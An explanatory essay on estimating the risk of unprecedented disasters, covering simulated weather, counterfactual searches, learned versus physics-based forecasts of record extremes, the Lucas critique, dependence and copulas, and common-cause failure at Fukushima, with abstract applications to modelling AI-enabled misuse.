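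### Searching simulated weather

An analyst can generate sequences with a physical model instead of listing them. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues did this in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017) for the storms that flooded the Thames valley in the winter of 2013–14. Southeast England had 205 mm of rain that January, 30% more than in any previous January for over a century.

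The team used a climate model that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses for forecasting. For each year from 1980 to 2015, they started the model from the observed state of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice, and ran it 40 times from each of two starting months. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon diverged into different but physically possible winters. This gave 22,400 simulated months between October and March, over 100 times as many as in the observed record.

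Thompson and colleagues next checked whether the model's rain resembled real rain. They drew thousands of artificial records from the simulations, each as long as the real one, and calculated each one's average, spread, asymmetry and heaviness of the tails. A region passed if all four real values fell within the central 95% of the artificial ones. The model's atmospheric cells are about 60 km across, too coarse to fully capture the extra rain that hills produce. The team reported results only for four English regions that passed.

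Several of the 4,200 simulated Januaries in southeast England were wetter than January 2014. In any one winter, the region had a 7% chance of at least one month breaking the rainfall record for its time of year, so a new record was about as likely as not within ten winters. The chance of a record in at least one of the four regions was 34% each winter. The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall* reports that the method also contributed to a government review of flood defences.

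The large number of simulated months greatly narrows the uncertainty. When Thompson and colleagues used only 35 simulated years at a time, as many as the observations would have provided, the upper estimates gave a 1% yearly chance of a month with at least 234 mm. The full set of simulations gave 0.05%. That figure rests on only two simulated events, and the team warned that simple counting becomes unreliable for events with a chance below about 0.1%.

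This method depends most on the second premise. If the model's equations are right, they determine how moisture, wind and pressure depend on one another, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate correlations or list the pathways. In some of the simulated wet months, moist subtropical air moved north under pressure patterns that do not normally bring storms to Britain. An analyst who listed only the patterns behind the wettest observed Januaries would have missed these patterns.

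Errors in a model's equations affect every run, so running the same model more times does not reduce them. Thompson and colleagues said their results might be overconfident because they used a single model. They also treated the climate as unchanging from 1980 to 2015. Their check on the model was weaker than it looks, because the real record they compared it with already included January 2014. A physical model can also make a real event look almost impossible, as happened with the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

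### Downward counterfactuals

A third approach is to take a past event and imagine a worse version of it, which Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, calls a downward counterfactual. A group of analysts starts with a past disaster or near miss, and they take turns suggesting changes that would each have increased the loss by perhaps another 10%. The event might have struck at a different hour or place, or released more energy, or the authorities might have made a worse decision. The group stops when nobody can think of another plausible change.

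Woo's main example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed 230,000 people. In 1999 geologists published evidence from coral that an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra had been larger than previously thought, possibly magnitude 9.2. Its tsunami had spread mostly into open ocean. Analysts could have supposed that the earthquake reached 9.2 and that the fault broke further northwest, as it had in 1861. Moving the break 1,000 km in that direction would have sent the tsunami towards Sri Lanka, southeast India and Thailand. The death toll would have been catastrophic because no warning system covered the Indian Ocean.

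Woo constructed this path after 2004, when he knew where it had to end. As he acknowledges, small changes to past events can combine in many thousands of ways, and most of the imagined disasters will never happen. The example shows that the path existed in 1999, but not whether anyone would have picked it out. The evidence that such a search was needed is stronger. Three months before the tsunami, seismologists published a hazard model that allowed for a magnitude 9.2 earthquake on the Sumatra fault zone. They considered only ground shaking, as was usual in such work, and so left out the tsunami.

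The search is mainly a way to improve the fourth premise. It requires knowing the parts and their relations well enough to tell a plausible change from an impossible one, but it does not require probabilities. It also depends on the historical record. Woo concedes that there would have been nothing to start from without any knowledge of the 1833 earthquake.

Analysts can attach probabilities if they know more. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, does this for the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat:

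P(eruption) = frequency of unrest × P(eruption | unrest)

The standard catalogue listed only one eruption, in 1630, which suggests a yearly chance of about 0.3%. But the volcano also had three periods of unrest in the century or so before it erupted again in 1995. Woo treats these as failed eruptions and estimates a yearly chance of about 1%, which implies that roughly one period of unrest in three would lead to an eruption. Near misses are useful data here, but the result depends on a judgement about how near they were.

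The third premise is easy to meet in some counterfactuals and very hard in others. An earthquake in Nepal in 2015 killed about 9,000 people and wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, but it struck on a Saturday, when the schools were closed. The timing of earthquakes does not depend on school hours, so Woo could estimate the chance of it striking during lessons at about 20%. If it had, even one death per wrecked classroom would have added more than 25,000 to the death toll.

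Replacing an accident with a deliberate act is harder. Loss of power to a control system during maintenance led to a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, in 2010, and Woo points out that a cyber attack might have had the same effect. The accident provides evidence about what happens once the control system loses power, but almost none about how often someone would try to deliberately cut the power, because attackers choose their targets.

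### Storylines

In *Storylines as a way of characterizing compound events*, the climate scientist Shepherd (2017) gives up probability altogether. A storyline is a physically based account of how a past event unfolded or how a plausible future one might. The analyst asks which factors drove the event and whether those factors, or changes in them, are plausible. Shepherd compares a storyline to one pathway through a network of causes, and considers the approach well suited to compound events, which are very difficult to analyze with statistical methods.

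A storyline for the flooded town might begin with a wet autumn that saturates the soil. A slow storm then fills the river and pushes the sea against the wall at high tide, and the pumps stop when the power fails. An analyst can change one link at a time, for example by raising the sea level by 20 cm or giving the pumps their own generator, and calculate how the water's depth would change. The town's engineers can use the results even if nobody knows how likely the storm is.

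A storyline therefore needs only the first two premises, and only for the factors along its own path. The analyst must know that the conditions can occur together but needn't know how often they do, and a single storyline isn't meant to cover the other ways the town might flood. However, a council with a limited budget can't use storylines alone to choose between a higher sea wall and a new fire station. To compare the two, it needs at least a rough probability for each disaster, which requires the third and fourth premises.

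### Which kinds of missing precedent simulation can address

Simulation is most likely to work when known parts combine in a new way, as the river and the sea did in the town. The analyst still has to work out how the parts interact and how often they coincide, and neither is easy. The town's model adds the surge to the river flow, but a high sea may also hold the river back, raising the water by more than the sum of the two. Records of the river and the sea on separate days would not show this.

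An event of record size suits this method just as well if ordinary values combine to produce it, as in the town's flood. If one of the parts must exceed its own record, the analyst has to extrapolate that part or rely on theory, and the theory may be wrong. Before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan in 2011 and killed about 20,000 people, no hazard model for the region allowed for one so large. Woo attributes this largely to confidence in a leading seismologist's estimate that earthquakes there could not exceed magnitude 8.2. Running those models more times would not have simulated a larger earthquake, because the limit was one of their inputs.

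Building an event from its parts works poorly when one part is a new mechanism, because the analyst lacks that part, its relations to the others, and the pathway that runs through it. If a fire service had built a detailed model of garage fires before electric cars became common, it could have run the model a million times without producing a battery that reignites after the crew has put it out. The main exception is a model built on general physical laws, which can produce pathways that nobody listed, as the rainfall simulations did. It can do so only if the new mechanism follows from laws already in the model, and there are no comparable laws for what people will decide to do with a new tool.

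The amateur's use of AI agents to rob 14 companies is a fairly favourable case for this kind of forecasting, if the agents exploited familiar weaknesses. An analyst could in principle have estimated the risk of such an attack beforehand from how common the weaknesses were, how many people wanted to exploit them, and how much skill the agents could replace.

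## Whether models keep working in new conditions

Suppose the flooded town's engineers have measured their river for decades and found that every extra 10 cubic metres per second of flow raises the water by 10 cm. A straight line fits their records almost perfectly, but the records all come from days when the river stayed between its banks. Once the river overflows, the water spreads across the fields, and the same extra flow might raise it by only 2 cm. The line would then overestimate how high the flood rises.

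A relation persists if it still holds outside the conditions in which people observed it. A good fit to past data shows only that a model matches the relation within the range of those data. In the river example, the valley didn't change, but the engineers had measured only part of the relation. A map of the valley would have shown them where the line would fail. The relation itself can also change. If a builder narrowed the channel, for example, even a perfect description of the old river would mislead the engineers.

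Weather forecasting is a good test of the kind of failure seen with the river, because the laws of physics stay the same from year to year and two very different kinds of model forecast the same weather.

### Record-breaking weather

A physics-based weather model is a mechanistic simulation that divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point extends the forecast to several days. Most learned models contain no equations of motion. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that learned models now match or beat physics-based models on most of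 the main accuracy scores.

Those scores average over all weather, most of which resembles something in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked separately at weather unlike anything in the training data. They tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with operational versions of the first two. They compared these with HRES, the physics-based, high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many meteorologists consider it the best model of its kind.

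The team divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the training data. Any 2020 value beyond these extremes counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

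In ordinary weather, all three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than every learned model at almost all lead times. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, two years more than the others, which should have helped it, if anything.

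The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They forecast too little heat on record hot days and too little cold on record cold days, as if each place had a soft limit near its past extreme. If a model's forecasts for a town never went above 40 °C, they would be too low by at least 1 degree on a 41 °C day and at least 4 degrees on a 44 °C day. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant however large the margin, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

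Testing forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme can make a bad forecaster look good. Someone who predicts record heat every day will do well if the judges look only at days of record heat. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Selecting events this way could have favoured HRES here if HRES predicted extremes too often.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They also reported errors for HRES across all weather, and its forecasts showed no sign of exaggeration. They compared precision, the share of forecast records that happened, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A forecaster who always predicts a record has perfect recall but very low precision. HRES had better precision than the learned models at the same level of recall. Finally, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which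 both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had the smaller errors.

The records provide less independent evidence than their number implies, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. But the results were similar for 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were quite different. The team also repeated the comparison using ECMWF's own analysis of the weather as the standard for both kinds of model, and HRES was again more accurate.

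The learned models seem to have failed at extrapolation, rather than just being too cautious. Their developers trained them to minimize average squared error, which encourages caution. If a heatwave is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 44 °C, such a model does best by forecasting 41 °C, so it will underestimate the worst outcome even if it represents the physics perfectly. This effect should be greatest several days ahead, when the future is most uncertain, but the gap between HRES and the learned models was largest at short lead times.

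All the learned models in the test gave a single forecast. Newer ones generate many possible futures, which avoids much of the smoothing. Zhang and colleagues expect these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same history, but did not test them. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that only a handful dealt explicitly with such events, almost all using single-forecast models. In one exception, a study of a heatwave in northern China in June 2023, a learned model that generates many forecasts did better than ECMWF's equivalent. The advantage of physics-based models is therefore well supported against the learned models in the 2020 test, but much less certain against the latest ones.

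### Learning from similar events elsewhere

Removing extreme events from the training data is a more direct way to test extrapolation. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They trained some versions on all weather from 1979 to 2015 and others on data without tropical storms of roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested both on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

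The versions without strong storms in their training data forecast ordinary weather just as well as the others, but they could not forecast Category 5 storms. The team had removed every tropical storm with a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. The forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, though real Category 5 storms fell below 970. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Versions that lost the same amount of randomly chosen data did fine, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure.

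The team also trained a model on data that left out strong storms only in the western Pacific. The model could still forecast some of them, apparently because its data included similar storms in the Atlantic. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Many had equally low pressure, but their mechanism is different. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical storms get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

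This transfer between regions probably explains the best-known case of learned models predicting unprecedented weather. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in a day in April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. Over a wider area around the city, the heaviest 12-hour rainfall averaged 60 mm, while the most in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

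Two researchers from the cyclone experiment also worked on a study of this storm, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It found that many storms of the same type had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The team then trained GraphCast further on data altered so that no such storm outside the Dubai area had more than 30 mm of rain, and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. Altering the data should have made little difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker local storms.

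The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the model's training data included similar storms elsewhere. Generalising from other places is useful, especially where local records are short, but it requires a similar event to have happened somewhere. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so this case is not evidence that learned models beat physics-based ones at forecasting such events.

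### Hurricanes and rivers

Learned models have had their clearest success in forecasting the paths of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared Google DeepMind's FGN, one of the newer models that produce many forecasts, with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual path for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. It was also better at locating the strongest winds, though it underestimated their speed.

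Chalumeau and colleagues also tested GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, which beat the physics-based forecasts of location on 78% of the same storms. Like FGN, it underestimated the strongest winds. A different version of GenCast beat the physics-based forecasts 68% of the time on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

These results contradict the 2020 test less than they appear to. Sun and colleagues note in their cyclone experiment that large-scale winds mostly determine a storm's path, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is exceptionally strong, so a record hurricane can follow an ordinary path. AI models can lose their advantage when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but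 did worse on the rare storms that suddenly turned.

FGN underestimated the storms' intensity, but it largely preserved the relation between central pressure and wind speed. Lower pressure usually accompanies stronger wind. Chalumeau and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two across forecasts, where −1 means that lower pressure always comes with stronger wind. FGN scored −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis of the same storms.

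River forecasting provides stronger evidence that learned models can sometimes work beyond their data. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained a neural network to predict river flow from rainfall, temperature and other conditions in 498 American river basins. In one test, they trained it only on years whose largest flood was of a size that occurs about once every five years or more often, then used it to predict flow in years with bigger floods.

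Over all those years, the network did better on most measures than two conventional models, one of which had the advantage of being calibrated on years that included large floods. For the very largest floods, *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the network as beating one of the conventional models and being slightly worse than the other. This is still a respectable result for a model trained without any large floods. But the floods were new only for their own basins, and the network was trained on all 498 basins together. It may have learned about large floods in one river from ordinary ones in another, much as GraphCast did for Dubai.

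Baste and colleagues also show that this kind of network has a ceiling. Leaving aside changes of units, its final step calculates the river's flow as:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

The numbers b and w are fixed after training. Each h depends on the weather, but the network's design keeps it between −1 and 1. The predicted flow can therefore never exceed b plus the sum of the sizes of the 64 weights, however much rain falls. For a network trained on 196 Swiss catchments, the calculated limit was 73 mm a day, measured as a depth of water over the catchment. The largest flood in the training data was 183 mm, so the network could not reproduce it.

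When tested on rainfall of a severity expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, the network predicted that a smaller share of the rain would reach the river as rainfall increased. Real catchments generally do the opposite, because saturated soil can absorb little more. A hybrid model, in which a neural network adjusts the settings of a conventional river model, did not show this error. More data and a larger network can raise the highest flow the network can predict, but they did not guarantee sensible predictions. A model may therefore pass a test on moderately large floods and still fail on larger ones.

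### What makes a relation persist

Some relations persist because they follow from laws that have no known exceptions on the scale that matters. Over any period, the water that enters a valley equals the water that leaves it plus any change in the amount stored there:

water in = water out + change in storage

Physical laws hold for a drizzle and for the worst storm in 10,000 years. A physics-based model can apply them to conditions nobody has observed, which is probably the main reason HRES did better on record-breaking events.

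Conservation laws don't determine everything, however. The engineers can't work out from the water balance alone how fast rain soaks into a particular field. Weather models also approximate processes smaller than their grid cells, such as individual storm clouds. Modellers adjust these approximations to match past weather, so the approximations may fail in new conditions, just as a fitted curve may.

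In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. In a study described by Messori and colleagues, Schumacher and others found that learned models predicted the front's arrival three to four days ahead better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front, which high-resolution physics-based models partly captured. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the learned models had learned the typical speed of such fronts from past cases. If so, the same reliance on typical cases that improved their timing also made their temperature forecasts worse.

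Adding a true law to a learned model does not necessarily make it more reliable either. Frame and colleagues built a second network that had to account for all the water, and it did worse on the large floods than the unconstrained one, although it still beat the conventional models on most measures. Rainfall measurements contain errors, and a model that must account for all the water may be less able to correct for them. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's storms did not obey a basic balance between wind and pressure, even in the versions that forecast strong storms fairly well. The lack of strong storms in the training data hurt the forecasts more than the failure to obey this balance.

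A relation is more likely to persist when the model represents the process that produces it and that process stays the same in the new conditions. Combining methods can help. Messori and colleagues report a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale weather and a regional physics-based model calculated the rain. The combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based model supplied both.

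### When people respond to the change

People, unlike air, change their behaviour in response to forecasts and laws. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) used this to criticise the models that governments then used to choose economic policies. Their equations were fitted to past behaviour, such as how much people spend when their income rises. Lucas argued that the equations summarised decisions people had made under old policies. He concluded that they were a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because it would change those decisions and therefore the equations.

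Consumer spending was one of his examples. In a simplified version, households have ten years left to live, earn no interest on savings, and want to spend the same amount every year. The government occasionally gives them a surprise payment of $1,000, and they spread it over the ten years:

$1,000 ÷ 10 = $100 of extra spending a year

An economist who studies the records finds that households spend 10 cents of each extra dollar in the year they receive it. The equation fits beautifully. The government then promises to pay $1,000 every year, and the economist forecasts $100 of extra spending per household. But the households now expect $10,000 over ten years:

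$10,000 ÷ 10 = $1,000 of extra spending a year

The forecast is too low by a factor of ten, although the households' preferences have not changed. More years of surprise payments would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong number. Lucas accepted that such equations could still forecast well in the short term while policy stayed much the same, so a record of good forecasts did not show that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

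The usual reply is to model people's aims and constraints instead of their past behaviour. Here the aim is steady spending and the constraint is total income over ten years. A model with both gives the right answer for the surprise payment and the permanent one. Like the physical laws in a weather model, aims stay the same while conditions change.

Households' aims are less dependable than physical laws, and households also act on what they believe. If they expect the next government to cancel the payments after two years, they will count on only $2,000 in total and spend an extra $200 a year. Economists must therefore estimate beliefs as well as aims, and either may change in ways that past data don't show.

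### Attackers as decision-makers

Lucas's argument applies to people who might misuse AI because past attack rates also reflect decisions made under past conditions. Suppose a fraud succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $5,000 when it does, for an average gain of $50 per attempt. If each attempt takes $200 worth of work, a fraudster who cares only about money won't attempt it, and there will be no such frauds on record. If an AI system cuts the cost to $20, each attempt makes an average profit of $30. Extending the old record would still give a forecast of zero, but a simple model of fraudsters' aims and constraints would predict that the frauds begin.

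This approach is promising because AI may often change what people can do more than what they want. For example, the amateur who used AI agents against 14 companies seems to have wanted money, as many earlier thieves did.

Economists can study millions of purchases to learn what households want, but attackers hide their plans, and the most dangerous ones are few. Misjudging one household barely changes an estimate of total spending, whereas a single unusual attacker could cause most of the damage from a rare kind of attack. Attackers also have different motives. A thief may give up when the expected profit disappears, while somebody who wants revenge or publicity may accept a large loss. Some attackers will overestimate what an AI system can do for them and fail, and others won't realise for months that it could help. Attackers and defenders will also keep adapting to each other as AI changes,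 so even a correct estimate may soon be out of date.

The technical parts of an attack model are more likely to keep working in new conditions than the parts that predict what people will do. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, it does so whether a person or an AI agent enters them. An analyst can test that rule and rely on it until someone changes the system. Testing the system cannot show how many people will try to get in or which accounts they will choose, because that depends on what those people decide.

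A model of misuse will usually contain both kinds of relation, and the weaker one can have the larger effect on the result. Suppose tests show that an attack succeeds 2% of the time. An analyst who expects 100 attempts a year will forecast two successful attacks. If cheaper tools raise the number of attempts to 1,000 and the success rate stays at 2%, there will be 20. Measuring the success rate more precisely would not have prevented this error.

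## Joint probability and common causes

Cheaper AI tools could increase both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. An analyst who estimates the two separately may get both averages right but still underestimate the damage, because most of it would come in years when both are high. The third premise of simulation is that the analyst knows how such quantities depend on one another.

The joint probability of two events is the probability that both happen. It equals the probability of the first times the conditional probability of the second, which is its probability given that the first has happened:

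P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

An analyst can multiply the probabilities of two events to get the probability of both only if the events are independent, meaning that P(B | A) = P(B). If the flooded town's sea and river are each dangerously high on 1% of days, and the two are independent, both will be high on the same day about once in 27 years. If the river is instead high on 30% of the days when the sea is high, this will happen about once a year.

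A storm that raises both the river and the sea is a common cause, meaning a condition that makes several parts of an event more likely. Once the town's analysts know that a storm has arrived, they may learn little more about the river from the height of the sea. They can then estimate each part separately, with and without a storm, and average the two cases.

### One cause behind four steps

Suppose an attack needs four steps, each with a 0.3 probability of success. If the steps are independent, the probability that all four succeed is:

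0.3⁴ = 0.0081

Now suppose that success depends on the attacker's AI system. With probability 0.2 its capability is high, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise each step succeeds with probability 0.15. The average for a single step has not changed:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3

If the steps are independent once the capability is known, the probability that all four succeed is:

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴ = 0.1312 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.13

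This is about 16 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the high-capability case. No one could have found the difference from data on any single step, because each step succeeds 30% of the time in both models.

Multiplying still works if the analyst revises each factor in light of the steps before it. One success raises the probability that the system is highly capable from 0.2 to 0.6, and three successes raise it to 0.98. The correct product is therefore:

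0.3 × 0.6 × 0.825 × 0.886 ≈ 0.13

The error from assuming independence grows with the length of the chain, from a factor of 2 for two steps to 5.5 for three and 16 for four.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. One remedy they describe is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. The four-step model is a very small Bayesian network, with arrows from capability to each step. SaferAI, the research group where most of these researchers work, makes the probabilities of the steps in its own attack models depend on benchmark scores.

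*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes Markov chains, in which the probability of the next stage depends on the system's current state. That state must include the system's capability. If it records only that the last step succeeded, every factor after the first is 0.6 and the result is 0.065, half the correct value.

### The three terms of the misuse formula

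Wisakanto and colleagues call their formula of capability, misuse and harm a simplified example, and warn that one step may affect the likelihood of later ones. They add that analysts must consider how many opportunities for each step arise in the period.

The product is correct only if each probability is conditioned on everything the earlier terms imply. The misuse term must reflect who would misuse the capability, given the form it would take and what it would cost. The harm term must be estimated for attacks by those people, using that system, against the defences of that time, rather than averaged over today's attacks.

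"The capability exists" is also a vague condition, because capabilities come in degrees. In this invented example, one capability level affects all three terms:

| Capability | Probability | Misuse at this level | Harm given misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Modest | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Strong | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

The capability exists with probability 0.9. Averaged over the modest and strong cases, the probability of misuse is 0.2 and that of harm is 0.05. These are the values used when the formula first appeared, and their product is 0.009. Calculating each level separately gives a higher figure:

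0.72 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.023

Strong systems attract more misuse. They make up 20% of the cases where the capability exists but 60% of the misuse cases, so the correct harm term is 0.13 rather than 0.05.

Dependence can also reduce the risk. Touzet and colleagues note that advances in AI might improve attacks and defences at the same time. If strong systems helped defenders more, misuse might lead to harm 1% of the time with a strong system and 6% of the time with a modest one. All three averages would stay the same, but the total would fall to about 0.005. An analyst who knew only the averages, even precisely, could not tell this case from the one in which the total is four times as high.

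### Copulas and joint extremes

Sea level and river flow vary continuously, so an analyst can't describe them fully with two or three cases. A copula, the kind of function that linked weather stations in the analysis of the 2021 heatwave, joins their separate distributions into one. It works with ranks, so a sea level higher than on 99% of days becomes 0.99, whatever its height in metres. A theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar guarantees that such a function exists for any two quantities:

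P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F and G are the separate distributions and C is the copula. For independent quantities, C multiplies the two ranks. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* points out that switching from metres to feet or taking logarithms does not change the copula. The town's analysts could therefore fit one distribution to the tide gauge and another to the river gauge, then choose a copula to join them.

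The choice of copula matters most for extremes. Two common copulas are the Gaussian, based on the bell curve, and the Student t, based on a similar curve with heavier tails. The table compares them, both at a correlation of 0.5, with four degrees of freedom for the Student t (fewer degrees mean heavier tails).

| If one quantity exceeds its | Chance that the other does too, Gaussian | Chance that the other does too, Student t |
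|---|---|---|
| median | 67% | 67% |
| 99th percentile | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th percentile | 5% | 26% |

Tail dependence is the value this chance approaches as the threshold becomes more extreme. Formulas in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) give zero for the Gaussian copula and, with these settings, about 25% for the Student t. Counting how often both quantities exceed their medians could not distinguish the two copulas, even though the chances they give differ fivefold for a one-in-a-thousand event. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* warns that choosing a type of copula amounts to deciding in advance whether extremes coincide.

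Tail dependence is hard to estimate directly from data. *Upper tail dependence in rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi, Bárdossy and Kilsby, 2014) tested two common estimators on simulated samples of 1,000 pairs from four copulas, two of which had no tail dependence. At a given correlation, one estimator gave almost the same answer whichever copula had produced the data. The other correctly found no tail dependence in Gaussian data only when the correlation was low. Both did worse on samples of 75, and hydrologists usually have just 50 to 100 observations.

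Serinaldi and colleagues found that in real rainfall records, the dependence between two places could be even weaker than in the Gaussian copula, and that data on pairs of places did not fully explain how three places behaved together. An engineer who assumes that extremes coincide may therefore build a wall higher and costlier than necessary, while one who assumes they don't may build it too low.

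Knowing the common cause of joint extremes can help estimate their probability when counting them fails. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* treats the market as a factor that partly drives each company's share price, and uses this to calculate how often a share should crash together with the market. The results agreed well with what happened in the market's ten largest daily losses, which were not used for calibration. This is encouraging, but stock markets provide thousands of days of data on both the shared factor and the individual shares.

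### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have dealt with the problem for decades, because reactors rely on backups. Suppose a diesel generator fails 1 time in 100. If failures are independent, two generators fail together 1 time in 10,000 and three fail together 1 time in a million. But suppose 5% of each generator's failures come from something that disables all of them, such as contaminated fuel. The probability that all fail is then:

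two generators: 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

three generators: 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

If the generators failed independently, the third would make the plant a hundred times safer, but it hardly helps when they share a common cause of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that common causes can be a major reason highly redundant systems fail, and gives the accident at Three Mile Island as an example.

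The *Reactor Safety Study* considered shared causes in 1975, but analysts later needed a standard way to find and measure them. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988) provided a four-stage procedure. Analysts model the system's logic, identify groups of components that could fail together, model the common causes and analyse data on them, and then calculate the system's reliability and interpret the result.

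*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of common cause failures in American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1998, and it initially covered events from 1980 to 1995. Analysts use it to estimate alpha factors, the shares of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) quotes the NRC's criteria for including an event, which require, among other things, that at least two components fail or be degraded because of a single shared cause, and close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt.

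Even with this database, dependence is the weak part of the calculation. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total, but very little about how often several fail together. The frequency of common-cause failures also changes. Ma and colleagues report that the NRC, in its updates, moved the start of its data from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997 because these failures had become much less frequent. Analysts of AI misuse have no comparable database, and the systems they study change far faster than pumps and valves.

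### The earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off all outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed. According to the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), the second tsunami wave arrived 50 to 51 minutes after the earthquake. Unit 1 lost alternating current at once and battery power nine minutes later.

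The backups were separate machines, but they were in similar places. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reports that most of the electrical switchgear it lists was in the basements of the turbine buildings. The ground at Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the local reference level, and the seawater pumps that cooled the generators were at only 4 metres. One of Unit 2's generators was on the ground floor of another building, but its switchgear was in that building's basement. A flood across the site could therefore disable generators, pumps, switchgear and batteries together.

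According to Power Magazine, the main protection against a tsunami was to place critical equipment above the highest wave the designers expected. This prevented common-cause failure only for waves up to that height. The generators would have survived every smaller wave, so records of those waves would have contained no information about how the generators would fail together. The same problem arises when choosing a copula from ordinary data.

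The Fukushima accident also weakened human safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* says the accident affected several reactors at once and left operators with little indication of what was happening.

The failures were strongly but not completely dependent. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan found that shaking had damaged many outside power connections, mainly their insulators, but the Onagawa and Fukushima Daini plants each kept one working connection. A model that assumed a great earthquake always destroys every line would therefore also have been wrong.

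Better treatment of dependence alone would not have produced a good forecast, because the region's hazard models left out earthquakes of that size.

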